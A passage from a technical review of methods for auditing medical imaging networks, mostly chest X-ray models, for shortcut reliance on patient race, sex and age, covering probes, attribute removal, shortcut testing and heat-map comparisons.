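The other method was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the features vary most. In the ordinary CheXpert network, the first direction separated images with disease from images without it. Plots of 3,000 patients, 1,000 from each racial group, showed no obvious pattern by race or sex, but younger patients clustered with images labelled "No Finding". In the three-task network, the first direction mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. Race and sex were strongly encoded, but in directions mostly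 at right angles to the one for disease, as in scenario B.

Statistical tests were less reassuring. Only the difference between Asian and Black patients was significant along the ordinary network's disease direction. But the network's final effusion scores differed significantly between Black patients and both other groups, and its "No Finding" scores between Asian patients and both other groups. The final scores are more relevant to reliance, because a head can give weight to a direction along which the features vary little. Even so, differences in scores might come from differences in the disease itself.

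Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race directly or indirectly, and warn that inspecting plots can miss weak links. They also think no inspection tool can replace well-designed validation studies.

### A foundation model with larger gaps

A foundation model is a large pre-trained encoder that developers reuse for many tasks. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) applied the same inspection to a proprietary encoder. It was trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States, over 700,000 of them from India. Users could send it images and receive features but could not alter it.

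The researchers compared the foundation model with their earlier CheXpert network on balanced test data. Along the three directions that mainly captured disease, 10 of 12 comparisons between the sexes or racial groups showed significant differences for the foundation model, compared with 4 of 12 for the CheXpert network. They then trained three disease heads of increasing complexity on the foundation model's features and measured performance as the share of sick patients found minus the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged. Relative to each model's average across groups, performance on "No Finding" was 6.8 to 7.8% lower for women, and performance on effusion was 10.7 to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These disparities were substantially larger than the CheXpert network's.

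The researchers concluded that the foundation model may be unsafe for clinical use. The performance gaps support that concern whatever their cause, but they don't establish that stronger encoding of demographics caused them. The foundation model's encoder was frozen, while all the CheXpert network's layers were trained on Stanford's images. The heads built on the foundation model also performed worse overall, so its features may have captured disease less well, especially in some groups. Yang and colleagues found that stronger encoding correlates with larger fairness gaps across many models, but that doesn't establish cause either.

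### Removing an attribute from the features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the encoding of patient characteristics separately from their use. The study covered 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 MIMIC-CXR patients, 10 findings and 24 patient attributes, 20 of which were other illnesses in the patients' records. It used six frozen encoders whose training data did not overlap with the test data.

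For each attribute, they first fitted a linear regression that predicted the features X from the attribute a. They subtracted the predicted part, which for an attribute with two values is essentially the difference between the groups' average features. They then trained a new linear disease head on what remained:

X̃ = X − X̂(a)

dependence = AUROC(X) − AUROC(X̃)

A positive value means that removing the attribute's linear signal made the findings harder to predict. The table gives averages over the encoders and findings.

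| Attribute | AUROC for reading the attribute | Fall in AUROC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.78 | 0.015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read but contributed almost nothing. Heart failure contributed the most, although it was harder to read. Age, which the researchers measured on a different scale, was third, with a fall of 0.012. The strength of the link between attribute and finding, measured by the odds ratio, explained about half of the variation in dependence, and encoding strength added less than one percentage point. This supports auditing the attributes most closely linked to the diagnosis before those easiest to read.

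Kim and colleagues also found that removing race barely changed the racial gap in AUROC, from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation as well widened it to 0.079. They infer that the gap does not come from a demographic signal that can be removed linearly. The gap may be partly noise, because it is the difference between the best and worst of four groups, some of them small. The groups' average AUROCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

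AUROC is not very sensitive to whether a network relies on group membership. Suppose that two groups of equal size have disease rates of 30% and 20%, and that the image provides the same evidence in both groups as in the earlier heart failure example. A network that uses group membership correctly has an overall AUROC of 0.923, and one that ignores it has 0.921, a difference of about 0.002, which is close to the fall that Kim and colleagues measured for race. Yet with a threshold of 50%, the first network misses 28% of sick patients in one group and 38% in the other, while the second misses 33% in both. The AUROC within each group is the same for both networks, so comparing AUROCs within groups cannot reveal this reliance either.

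Askari and Golnari (2026) did find a change in error rates in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They removed linear information about sex, race and age together from frozen CheXpert features, then trained small neural networks on the result. With the BiomedCLIP encoder, which Kim and colleagues also used, sick patients under 40 were more likely before removal to be labeled "No Finding" than those in the largest age group. Removal reduced the difference from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points and lowered AUROC by about 0.02. With a second encoder, RAD-DINO, the difference fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The racial gap also shrank with BiomedCLIP, but the change could have been due to chance.

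These results are better evidence of reliance on age than any probe provides, because the researchers changed the information and the errors changed with it. They still don't isolate age completely. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an attribute is correlated with a diagnosis, removing all linear information about the attribute either destroys the linear signal for the disease or leaves the attribute linearly readable among patients with the same diagnosis. Some of the change in errors could therefore come from lost information about disease.

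Linear removal also leaves other information behind. After Kim and colleagues removed the linear signals, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. Their linear disease heads could not use these non-linear patterns, but a head with several layers might. They then removed five attributes with a method that also reaches some non-linear patterns. Sex and race again had the smallest effects, about one-fifth as large as that of heart failure but slightly above zero. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) cites evidence that most well-known removal methods fail to remove demographic information accurately, so a small effect after removal may mean only that the removal was incomplete. Kim and colleagues also leave open whether their result would hold if developers retrained the encoder for a particular task, as they often do.

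### Running thirteen detectors at once

Different probes can disagree, so in *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined many tests in one software package that counts how many detectors report a shortcut. They evaluated 13 detectors that work on a model's features without access to the rest of the model, including probes, clustering methods and comparisons of predictions between groups.

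Three detectors reported a shortcut every time they were run on simulated features that contained none. These detectors were bias direction, which looks for a main axis of difference between groups; SIS, which looks for small sets of features sufficient to identify the group; and demographic parity. The table gives Cajas and colleagues' counts with and without these three.

| Dataset and attribute | Detectors that fired, of 13 | Without the three, of 10 |
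|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, sex | 6–8 | 3–5 |
| CheXpert, age and race | 6–7 | 3–4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age and race | 5 | 2 |

Even the adjusted counts may be too high. A fourth detector, called frequency, also reported a shortcut every time on simulated data that had 512 features and no shortcut, and RAD-DINO produces more features than that, 768. Without this detector, a single clustering method accounts for the race result for three of the four encoders tested on MIMIC-CXR. In the simulations, requiring at least 7 of 12 detectors to agree eliminated false alarms, but none of the results for the full MIMIC-CXR sample met that threshold.

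The detectors can also miss information that is clearly present. The probe detected sex in most encoders but never race. Sex is one of the easiest attributes to read from a chest X-ray, yet among 259 CheXpert images labelled "No Finding", the only detector to give a positive result for sex was bias direction, which always gives one. Age and race produced identical patterns of detection within every encoder, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to thresholds that turn different measurements into the same yes-or-no result.

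A more basic problem is the definition of a shortcut that the package uses:

I(E; A | Y) > 0

E stands for the features, A for the attribute and Y for the true diagnosis. I is mutual information, which here measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the attribute once the diagnosis is known. Conditioning on the diagnosis is useful because the diagnosis alone partly predicts the attribute. Its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference in disease rates between the two groups, according to a formula in He and colleagues. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate of effusion is 29.8% in patients above 60 and 17.2% in those below 60, which gives an AUROC of 0.56.

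But the definition does not take the disease head into account. In the two-feature example, the features reveal sex completely whatever the diagnosis, so the quantity is at its maximum even when the disease head gives sex zero weight. Healthy men and women also have visibly different chests, so almost any useful encoder would meet the definition. Even an encoder with random weights would probably meet it for race, given the AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.75 that Glocker and colleagues measured.

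A value of exactly zero would be informative. A prediction Ŷ computed from the features cannot contain more information about the attribute than the features do, so

I(Ŷ; A | Y) ≤ I(E; A | Y)

If the right side were zero, the left side would be too, and the model would satisfy separation, meaning its error rates would be equal across groups. If the right side is positive, the model may or may not satisfy separation. Cajas and colleagues accept that detecting an attribute in the features does not necessarily mean that the model relies on it or harms patients, and they treat detection as a reason to investigate further.

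## What happens when an auditor changes how much demographic information a model holds?

Kim and colleagues, like Askari and Golnari, removed information from a finished model's features, which left the encoder unchanged. Brown and colleagues intervene during training. In shortcut testing (ShorT), they train many versions of one diagnostic network that encode a demographic attribute to different degrees, then check whether the versions that encode it more strongly are also less fair.

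### The steps of shortcut testing

1. The auditor adds a second head to the network, so that one encoder feeds both a head for the disease and a head for the attribute.
2. The auditor picks a number λ that sets how the attribute head influences the encoder. Brown and colleagues used 25 values between −0.1 and +0.1.
3. The auditor trains the network five times at each value, with different random starting values, which gives 125 models.
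4. The auditor freezes each encoder and trains a new probe to measure how well the features reveal the attribute.
5. The auditor measures each model's diagnostic performance and its unfairness, and discards models that perform too poorly.
6. The auditor calculates the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness across the remaining models. It is 1 if both measures put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if neither measure tends to rise or fall with the other.

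The number λ works through the training steps. Each step shifts the encoder's adjustable numbers θ by

−η × (g_disease + λ × g_attribute)

where each g is the direction in which that head's loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. If λ is positive, the encoder learns features that make the attribute easier to predict. If λ is zero, the attribute head has no influence, and the result is an ordinary diagnostic network. If λ is negative, the encoder moves in the direction that makes the attribute harder to predict, while the attribute head goes on learning to predict it. This last setting is gradient reversal.

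The auditor has to confirm that changing λ changed the encoding. Brown and colleagues measured the encoding of age by the probe's average error in years, so a larger error means less information about age. For networks trained on the NIH chest X-rays, the lower bound was 6.4 years, the average error of a network trained entirely to predict age. The upper bound was 13.6 years, the average error from guessing the mean age for everyone. The probe on their ordinary network for pleural effusion was off by 11.9 years, about a quarter of the way from the upper bound to the lower one. The 125 models covered the range between the bounds. If they had covered only a small part of it, the correlation would have been unreliable.

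### Measuring unfairness by age

Many audits sort patients into age bands, but the limits of the bands are arbitrary. Brown and colleagues instead fitted two logistic regressions, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it. Each estimates how the odds that the network flags a patient change with age:

log-odds of a flag = constant + β × age

The separation coefficient s is the average size of the two slopes:

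s = (|β_sick| + |β_healthy|) / 2

A value of 0 means that neither detection nor false alarms rise or fall steadily with age. To convert s into a difference over a number of years, the auditor calculates exp(s × years). Over a decade, s = 0.02 gives exp(0.2) = 1.22, a difference of about 22%, and s = 0.01 gives a difference of about 10.5%.

Brown and colleagues describe these percentages as changes in performance, but the slopes of a logistic regression describe changes in odds. If a network finds 80% of sick patients at one age, the odds of detection are 4 to 1. Raising those odds by 22% gives 4.9 to 1, or 83% of patients, which is only three percentage points more. The difference is larger over a lifetime, since with a slope of 0.02, a network that finds 60% of sick 30-year-olds would find 80% of sick 80-year-olds.

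The coefficient also assumes that errors change in one direction with age, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. If a network missed many cases among both the youngest and the oldest patients but few among middle-aged patients, s could be close to zero.

### Effusion with three versions of the training data

In the NIH collection, patients with effusion are only about three years older than those without it. Brown and colleagues made two more versions of the data by leaving out images. For the age-biased version, they were more likely to drop older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For the balanced version, they chose images so that the two groups had nearly the same average age.

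| | Original | Age-biased | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 65,394 | 55,634 | 61,029 |
| Mean age with effusion | 51.3 | 55.8 | 50.1 |
| Mean age without effusion | 48.2 | 44.6 | 50.0 |
| AUROC of the ordinary network | 0.882 | 0.901 | 0.883 |
| Separation coefficient s | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| Difference in odds per decade | 12% | 49% | 2% |
| Correlation between age error and s | −0.224 | −0.668 | 0.116 |
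| p-value of the correlation | 0.016 | below 0.001 | 0.22 |

A larger age error means a network encodes age more weakly, and a larger s means it is less fair. If the network's unfairness comes from its use of age, s should fall as the age error rises, so a negative correlation is the sign of a shortcut here. The correlation was weakly negative with the original data, strongly negative with the age-biased data, and not statistically significant with the balanced data.

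The age-biased network had the highest AUROC, but only on test patients with the same skew. Its performance fell on the other two versions of the test data. In the age-biased series, gradient reversal roughly halved s and slightly lowered AUROC.

The experiment also gives direct evidence that a probe cannot measure unfairness. Brown and colleagues compared models whose age error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, so all of them encoded age about equally well. The average s was 0.0016 (1.6% per decade) for the 24 models trained on balanced data and 0.0384 (47% per decade) for the 43 trained on age-biased data.

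Results for two other findings were less clear on the original data. For atelectasis (partial lung collapse), fairness did not depend on age encoding, even though s was higher (0.016) than for effusion. For a label covering any abnormality, models that encoded age more strongly were fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network made too little use of age in that task. Both findings showed the expected shortcut pattern once the researchers biased the data. In the NIH data as collected, only one of three findings gave a positive result, and its p-value of 0.0156 is just below the 0.0167 threshold that the usual correction for three tests would set.

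### Race and an enlarged heart

For race, Brown and colleagues compared Black and White patients in CheXpert. An enlarged heart was recorded in 19.8% of Black patients' images and 11.5% of White patients', an odds ratio of about 1.9. They measured encoding by the probe's AUROC for race and unfairness by the difference in error rates between the two groups. A higher AUROC means stronger encoding, so a shortcut should here produce a positive correlation between AUROC and unfairness. The correlation across 123 models was 0.469 (p < 0.001).

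Some of these models were fairer than the ordinary network and diagnosed an enlarged heart just as well. The evidence of a shortcut is therefore stronger here than for effusion in the original data, where weaker encoding improved fairness only slightly and lowered performance.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of race. Among the training patients without an enlarged heart, Black women were on average 8.5 years younger than White women, and Black men 7.5 years younger than White men. Training an encoder to hide race may therefore also remove information about age, and either loss could explain the change in errors. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* recommends comparing groups within age bands when group membership correlates with age. Running the race test within such bands, or probing each model for age as well as race, would help separate the effects of race and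 age.

### A large gap without a detected shortcut

Brown and colleagues also tested a network that sorts photographs into 26 skin conditions, plus a category for all others. It was trained on 12,027 cases from remote dermatology clinics in California and Hawaii, in which patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. The network encoded age strongly. Age could be predicted from its encoding with an average error of 9.6 years, between bounds of 7.3 and 13.3. The network was also less likely to recognise acne in older patients.

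Its values of s ranged from 0.058 to 0.076. Brown and colleagues report a gap of up to 53% per decade, which is the fall in the odds, 1 − exp(−0.755). On the scale used for effusion, the same gap is an increase of 113%, because exp(0.755) = 2.13. The network was therefore considerably less fair than the one trained on age-biased X-rays.

Yet the correlation between age error and s was only −0.177, with a p-value of 0.075. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the cause. They suggest that acne may look different in older patients, or that labels or images may be worse for some ages.

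Failing to detect a shortcut is weak evidence that there is none, especially here. The correlation has the sign expected of a shortcut and is close to the −0.224 that counted as a positive result for effusion. With about a hundred models in each series, the two values are statistically indistinguishable. Age encoding also stayed close to the ordinary network's over a wide range of λ, so many of the models were nearly repeats of one another. The acne result does show that a strong skew, strong encoding and a large gap are not enough for a positive result.

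### How far the correlation supports a shortcut

A network can become fairer by becoming worse at detecting disease. If it flagged patients at random, its error rates would be the same at every age and s would be 0. So if gradient reversal damages the features that show disease, s may fall even if the network had no shortcut. Brown and colleagues guard against this by discarding effusion models with an AUROC below 0.80, a limit they call arbitrary. But the ordinary network scored 0.882, so models that performed considerably worse still counted. The balanced data don't rule out this explanation either, because s was already near zero there and had little room to fall. Comparing only models with similar AUROCs would be a better safeguard.

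The test can also flag a network whose probabilities are all correct. Suppose an auditor trained a series of models ranging from the heart failure network that uses age to the one that ignores it. The gap in missed cases between younger and older patients would close from 33 points to zero, while the AUROC across all patients would fall only from 0.938 to 0.921. By Brown and colleagues' definition, the reliance on age is a shortcut unless the auditor considers the 0.017 drop in AUROC considerable. Yet removing it would make the probabilities worse at the training hospital and better only at the second one.

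The rank correlation does not measure how much harm a shortcut does. If s fell very slightly but steadily as encoding weakened, the correlation would be close to −1 even though the effect on patients was trivial. The change in s itself would be more useful. In the age-biased series, s halved from 0.040 to about 0.020, so the difference in odds per decade fell from 49% to about 22%.

The choice of fairness measure also matters, according to the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*. For effusion, Brown and colleagues got similar results when they measured independence, sufficiency, or the largest gap between four age bands. But racial gaps on chest X-rays often appear in error rates and not in AUROC, so a test that measured unfairness by differences in AUROC could miss a shortcut that shifts one group's scores.

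The p-values reflect variation between training runs, not between patients, because every model in a series was tested on the same patients. Brown and colleagues considered this acceptable because their results varied less between samples of patients than between models. That may not hold in an audit with few patients in some groups. Significance tests can also mislead when they treat images from the same patient as independent. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled race labels among patients, so that any remaining difference was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant difference in false alarms 52% of the time. A test that resampled whole patients did so 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

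Brown and colleagues also tested ShorT on simulated data, where they controlled the correlation. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not. Each image also contained a red or green square, whose colour represented the sensitive attribute. ShorT flagged a shortcut in 3 of 50 trials when colour and digit were only weakly related, about as many as chance would produce, and in all 50 trials when they were strongly related.

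However, that strong relationship corresponds to an odds ratio of at least 30, while the natural skews listed earlier range from 1.2 to 6.7. ShorT gave significant results only when the correlation was high. Switching the colour of the square showed that some of the negative results at lower correlations were correct, because the network did not rely on the colour. But the simulation does not establish how often the method would detect a shortcut learned from a skew of the size found in clinical data.

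### Does gradient reversal change only the attribute?

The test assumes that λ changes how much the network encodes the attribute and little else. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives theoretical reasons to doubt this, based on an analysis of encoders trained against an attribute head. If the attribute and the diagnosis are correlated among the hardest cases, the attribute head can be equally accurate whether or not the encoder still uses the attribute. An encoder that does use it can also separate sick patients from healthy ones by a wider margin, so training favours that encoder. Low accuracy in the attribute head is therefore poor evidence that the encoder has stopped using the attribute.

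Brown and colleagues reduce this risk by training a new probe on every frozen encoder instead of relying on the age head's accuracy. Adding one or two hidden layers to the probe did not materially change their results. The probe still measures only how much age information the encoder holds, so it cannot show what happened to other information during training.

The main concern is that removing demographic information can also remove information about disease. When an attribute correlates with a diagnosis, signs of disease also carry some information about the attribute, so an encoder can't hide the attribute completely without losing some of those signs. A study by He and colleagues compared two ways of removing information from the features of chest X-rays in which chest tubes were strongly associated with a collapsed lung. One method removed the average difference between patients with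 and without tubes. The other removed that difference separately among patients with the disease and patients without it, and recovered most of the diagnostic performance that the simpler method had lost. Much of the original loss therefore came from removing signs of disease rather than from removing the shortcut. An auditor using ShorT who saw such a loss might wrongly conclude that the model had made good use of the attribute.

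Complete removal can even create unfairness. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) sets out the argument. If features contain no information about group membership, the network must flag the same share of every group. Suppose 40% of one group and 10% of another are sick. The error rates of the two groups must then add up to at least 30 percentage points, and the network cannot satisfy separation unless its predictions are useless. (The heart failure network that ignores age avoids this problem because it still flags more older patients, simply because more of them are sick.)

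As encoding weakens, unfairness may fall and then rise again. The rank correlation for such a U-shaped curve could be near zero even when there is a real shortcut. In one experiment with Dutch census records, the researchers lowered a probe's AUROC for sex from 0.77 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, and the gap in error rates grew from 0.05 to 0.31. On CheXpert images with an artificially strengthened link between sex and an enlarged heart, the AUROC for sex fell only to 0.64, from 0.98, and the gap shrank from 0.09 to 0.05. The researchers suggest that earlier studies reported benefits from removing demographic information because they hadn't fully removed it.

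When they instead removed information about sex separately among patients with and without an enlarged heart, the gap fell to 0.01. The AUROC for the diagnosis was 0.84 with both methods. An auditor could adapt ShorT in the same way, by varying and probing the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. The network could then still flag more patients in a group where more are sick.

Askari and Golnari's results include a small overshoot of this kind. With the BiomedCLIP encoder, sick patients aged 80 or over were at first 2.7 percentage points less likely to be labelled "No Finding" than those in the largest age group. After the researchers removed linear information about age, sex and race, these patients were 3.5 points more likely to be labelled that way. The gap reversed direction but grew by only 0.8 points, so a measure that ignores direction, as s does, would miss most of the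 change.

### Who can run the test

ShorT requires the training images, a record of each patient's age, sex or race, and the means to train 125 networks for every combination of finding and attribute. A hospital that has bought a finished model will rarely have all three, so the developer would have to run the test. The result applies to the data, network design and training method together, so another network from the same setup, including the one on sale, may rely on the attribute more or less than the result indicates.

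Removing information from frozen features takes much less computation. Askari and Golnari trained only small heads and repeated their main comparisons with three random seeds. Their approach works on an existing encoder, but the heads are new, so it doesn't test the head that a product uses. It also removed information about some attributes less completely. With the RAD-DINO encoder, a small neural network could still identify sex after the removal, with an AUROC of 0.994.

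Other recent tools avoid retraining but don't change how much demographic information the model holds. Cajas and colleagues excluded seven of the 20 detectors in their package from their benchmark because these needed access to the model's inner workings, examples supplied by the user or extra trained models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* describes a heat-map method that works on any finished model, but its developers acknowledge that it provides only correlational evidence.

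*Multi-View Echocardiographic Embedding for Accessible AI Development*, a study of heart ultrasound, is closer to ShorT because it varied the strength of adversarial training and compared diagnostic performance between patient groups. But it also treated how well a classifier could predict sex and race from the features as a proxy for shortcut learning. The effusion experiment is strong evidence against using this proxy, because models that encoded age equally well had separation coefficients that differed by a factor of more than 20.

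## Can heat maps or edited images reveal reliance on demographics?

Shortcut testing can show that a network becomes fairer as it encodes less about age, but it requires training more than a hundred networks and doesn't show which parts of an image influenced a prediction. Auditors can instead map those parts, or edit the image so that the patient appears to be of another sex, age or race and see whether the prediction changes.

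### What a heat map measures

A heat map, also called an attribution map, gives every pixel a score for its influence on one prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

influence of pixel p = |∂s / ∂xₚ|

where s is the network's score for the disease and xₚ is the brightness of the pixel. A large value means that a small change in brightness would change the score a lot. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, works on the coarse grid of features in a late layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image. SHAP and LIME hide parts of the image in many combinations and estimate each part's contribution from the changes in the score.

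These maps all show location, which is enough when the shortcut is an object in a particular place, such as a hospital's text tag in the corner of an X-ray. The signs of race are not confined to one spot. When Banerjee and colleagues blacked out any one ninth of a chest X-ray, race could still be predicted about as well as before. Signs of disease and signs of an attribute can also overlap. Breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, where pleural effusion collects, so a highlighted area there could reflect either one. Even if a map highlighted the cue for race, a radiologist would not recognise it.

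### Tests with planted tags, stripes and blur

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that an auditor does not already suspect. The researchers trained networks to sort hand X-rays by bone age, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave every image of one class a text tag, stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

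To confirm that a network used the mark, the researchers added it to images the network had placed in other classes. They classed a network as relying on the mark if more than 85% of these images moved to the marked class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so for any mark or class. The table gives the average similarity between heat maps for the tagged hand X-rays, where 1 means identical. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

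| Comparison | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| The two networks' maps of the same untagged image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that the maps highlight a tag when the network uses it. But they partly highlight the tag even when the network ignores it, so an auditor checking for a suspected tag could wrongly conclude that the network relies on it. All the heat-map methods performed poorly on the blur, which is the closest of the three marks to a demographic signal because people don't readily notice it.

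The bottom row covers an auditor who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. By their own scale, however, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the two networks. The maps did differ, then, but the difference didn't point to a tag because the images contained none.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. For networks with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heat maps, whether or not participants had been told about possible shortcuts. The median fell to 2 only in the group that knew what to look for and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user has defined with examples. *Debugging Tests for Model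 Explanations* (2020) had already found that people did not convincingly reject a network that recognised animals by their background, even though the heat maps highlighted it.

Within a year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replacing the human reader with a classifier. For each planted mark, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it, on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier to identify from a single heat map which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on networks it had not seen. It was right 72 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For unmarked images from the class linked to the mark, it was right 84 to 90% of the time. Heat maps can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut that people can't see. But the classifier needed many example networks whose shortcuts were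 already known, which an auditor of a medical product would not have.

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) reported a more favourable result on chest X-rays. The researchers trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark edge to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the images with the condition, in both the training and test data. The AUROC rose with the share of marked images and was almost 1 at 100%, so a model that relied on the shortcut would have scored well in ordinary testing.

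Sun and colleagues compared six explanation methods on images where adding the mark flipped the prediction. They measured how much of the mark fell within the highest-scoring 10% of pixels, and how much adding the mark changed the map. SHAP did best among the methods that work on any trained network, though it located the tag very well but the lines poorly. Attri-Net, a network designed to produce its own explanations, had the best overall balance. Guided backpropagation highlighted the marks about equally whether or not the network relied on them, which is consistent with the false alarms Adebayo and colleagues found.

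The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sun and colleagues scored each map against a mark whose position they knew, so no human reader had to discover it. Their main measure also couldn't work for a signal spread across the image. If a signal filled half the image, at most 20% of it could fall within the top 10% of pixels, even with a perfect map. Neither study tested a demographic attribute, and neither did the follow-up experiment in *Attri-Net* (2024). In that experiment, the network's summary of an enlarged heart legibly included a planted tag reading "CXR-ROOM1". The tag no longer appeared in the summary after the developers trained the network to avoid it.

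### OSCAR: comparing heat maps from three networks

If people can't recognise a demographic cue in a heat map, an auditor can compare the map with one from a network that is known to look for that attribute. OSCAR, the method that Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues published in December 2025, does this in six steps:

1. The auditor takes the disease network under audit and trains two more. A reference network learns the same diagnosis from data in which the attribute and the disease are unrelated. An attribute network learns to predict the attribute, for example sex, from the same balanced images.
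2. The auditor makes a heat map of every test image for each of the three networks.
3. The auditor divides the images into regions and ranks the regions of each map from most to least important.
4. For each network, the auditor takes the median rank of every region across all test images. This gives one ranking per network.
5. The auditor uses the reference network's ranking to predict the other two rankings by linear regression, and correlates what is left over. This is a partial correlation.
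6. The auditor maps how much each region contributed to that correlation.

A high partial correlation means that the audited network gives more weight than the reference network does to the regions that matter for predicting sex. The regression replaces a cruder method from the team's earlier Alzheimer's study, which subtracted rankings.

The researchers tested OSCAR on sex in three datasets: face photographs labelled by hair colour, CheXpert images labelled for pleural effusion, and ADNI brain scans labelled for Alzheimer's disease. They introduced a very strong sex skew into each dataset, using the near-total skew described earlier for CheXpert. In CheXpert, the partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, depending on how the researchers divided the image. It was 0.89 for the brain scans, although that training set had only two women with Alzheimer's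 disease and four healthy men.

The partial correlation fell towards zero when the skew in CheXpert was weakened. The result of a probe for sex barely changed in one of the two network types, so OSCAR tracked the strength of the shortcut better than the probe. The simple correlation between the audited and attribute networks' rankings also barely changed, which shows how much the method depends on the reference network.

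That dependence limits what the result means for a real product. As the researchers weakened the skew, the audited network's training data came to nearly match the reference network's, so the two networks differed only by chance, leaving little to correlate. A commercial network would also differ from the reference in its design, its training images and the hospitals they came from. The experiments don't show how often those differences would produce a high correlation by themselves.

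The p-values can also be misleading, because OSCAR computes them by shuffling regions as if each were independent. For one of the network types, Grad-CAM starts from a grid of only 7 by 7 values and enlarges it to cover about 200 regions or more. Neighbouring regions therefore get similar scores, which makes the correlation look more certain than it is.

The researchers also used the maps to weaken features in regions linked to sex and strengthen those linked to the diagnosis. On faces, this raised one network's accuracy in the worst-off group from 21% to 75%. On CheXpert, accuracy in that group rose from 26% to 30% in one type of network and fell from 35% to 33% in the other. They suggest that the signs of effusion appear in different places in different patients. The maps also showed that the signal for sex was spread across much of the chest, which would make it hard to suppress by location.

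### Several shortcut patterns in one dataset

OSCAR averages over all test images, so it can miss a cue that appears in different places in different patients. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, keep each image's rankings separate. They use the same three networks and compute two maps per image. The shortcut map shows where the audited network agrees with the attribute network beyond what the reference network explains. The task map shows where the audited network agrees with the reference network beyond what the attribute network explains. An algorithm then describes every image as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, and the auditor looks at the images that fit each pattern best.

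They tested the method on five datasets, each with a planted correlation between an attribute and the label. Among the medical datasets, only CheXpert used a demographic attribute (sex). The attribute was the hospital for tissue slides and the data source for skin photographs. In CheXpert, 10% of the training images went against the correlation. The accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of sex and diagnosis was 37 points for a vision transformer and 41 points for a conventional network. After balanced training, the gaps were 10 and 12 points.

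The shortcut patterns in CheXpert centred on the breast shadow and on areas below the lungs, while the task patterns centred on the lungs. The ten images that best fitted a pattern were all of women for some patterns and all of men for others. Ranking new images by the error rates of their patterns also helped the researchers to find errors, because the top fifth contained well over a fifth of them.

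To check whether the network used these regions, the researchers hid the eighth of the image with the highest shortcut scores. The results for CheXpert were mixed. In the conventional network, hiding the regions marked by the shared patterns narrowed the gap by 5.9 points, but hiding random regions narrowed it by 5.7. Hiding the regions marked by each image's own map narrowed it by 11.8 points, compared with 2.1 for random regions. In the vision transformer, hiding regions narrowed the gap by 7.3 points when they came from the shared patterns and widened it by 3.2 when they came from the images' own maps, while hiding random regions widened it by 20 points or more.

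Changing the network's internal features worked better. After five rounds of adjustment, the transformer's gap shrank by 20.3 points with almost no loss of accuracy. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate the shortcut, because the first round also amplified the regions linked to the diagnosis.

A shortcut map can also give a region a high score because both networks ranked it lower than expected, so a bright area is not always one the network used. The method handles one attribute at a time, and the auditor has to specify that attribute in advance and have it on record for every patient.

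### Searching without a named suspect

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for shortcuts that nobody has identified in advance. The auditor makes heat maps for many images of one class, or records which internal features mattered for each prediction, and groups the images by similarity. The images in a small, unusual group may share a shortcut, and a specialist examines them to decide whether they do. In a network for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, the method found groups of photographs with rulers, hair or a bluish tint.

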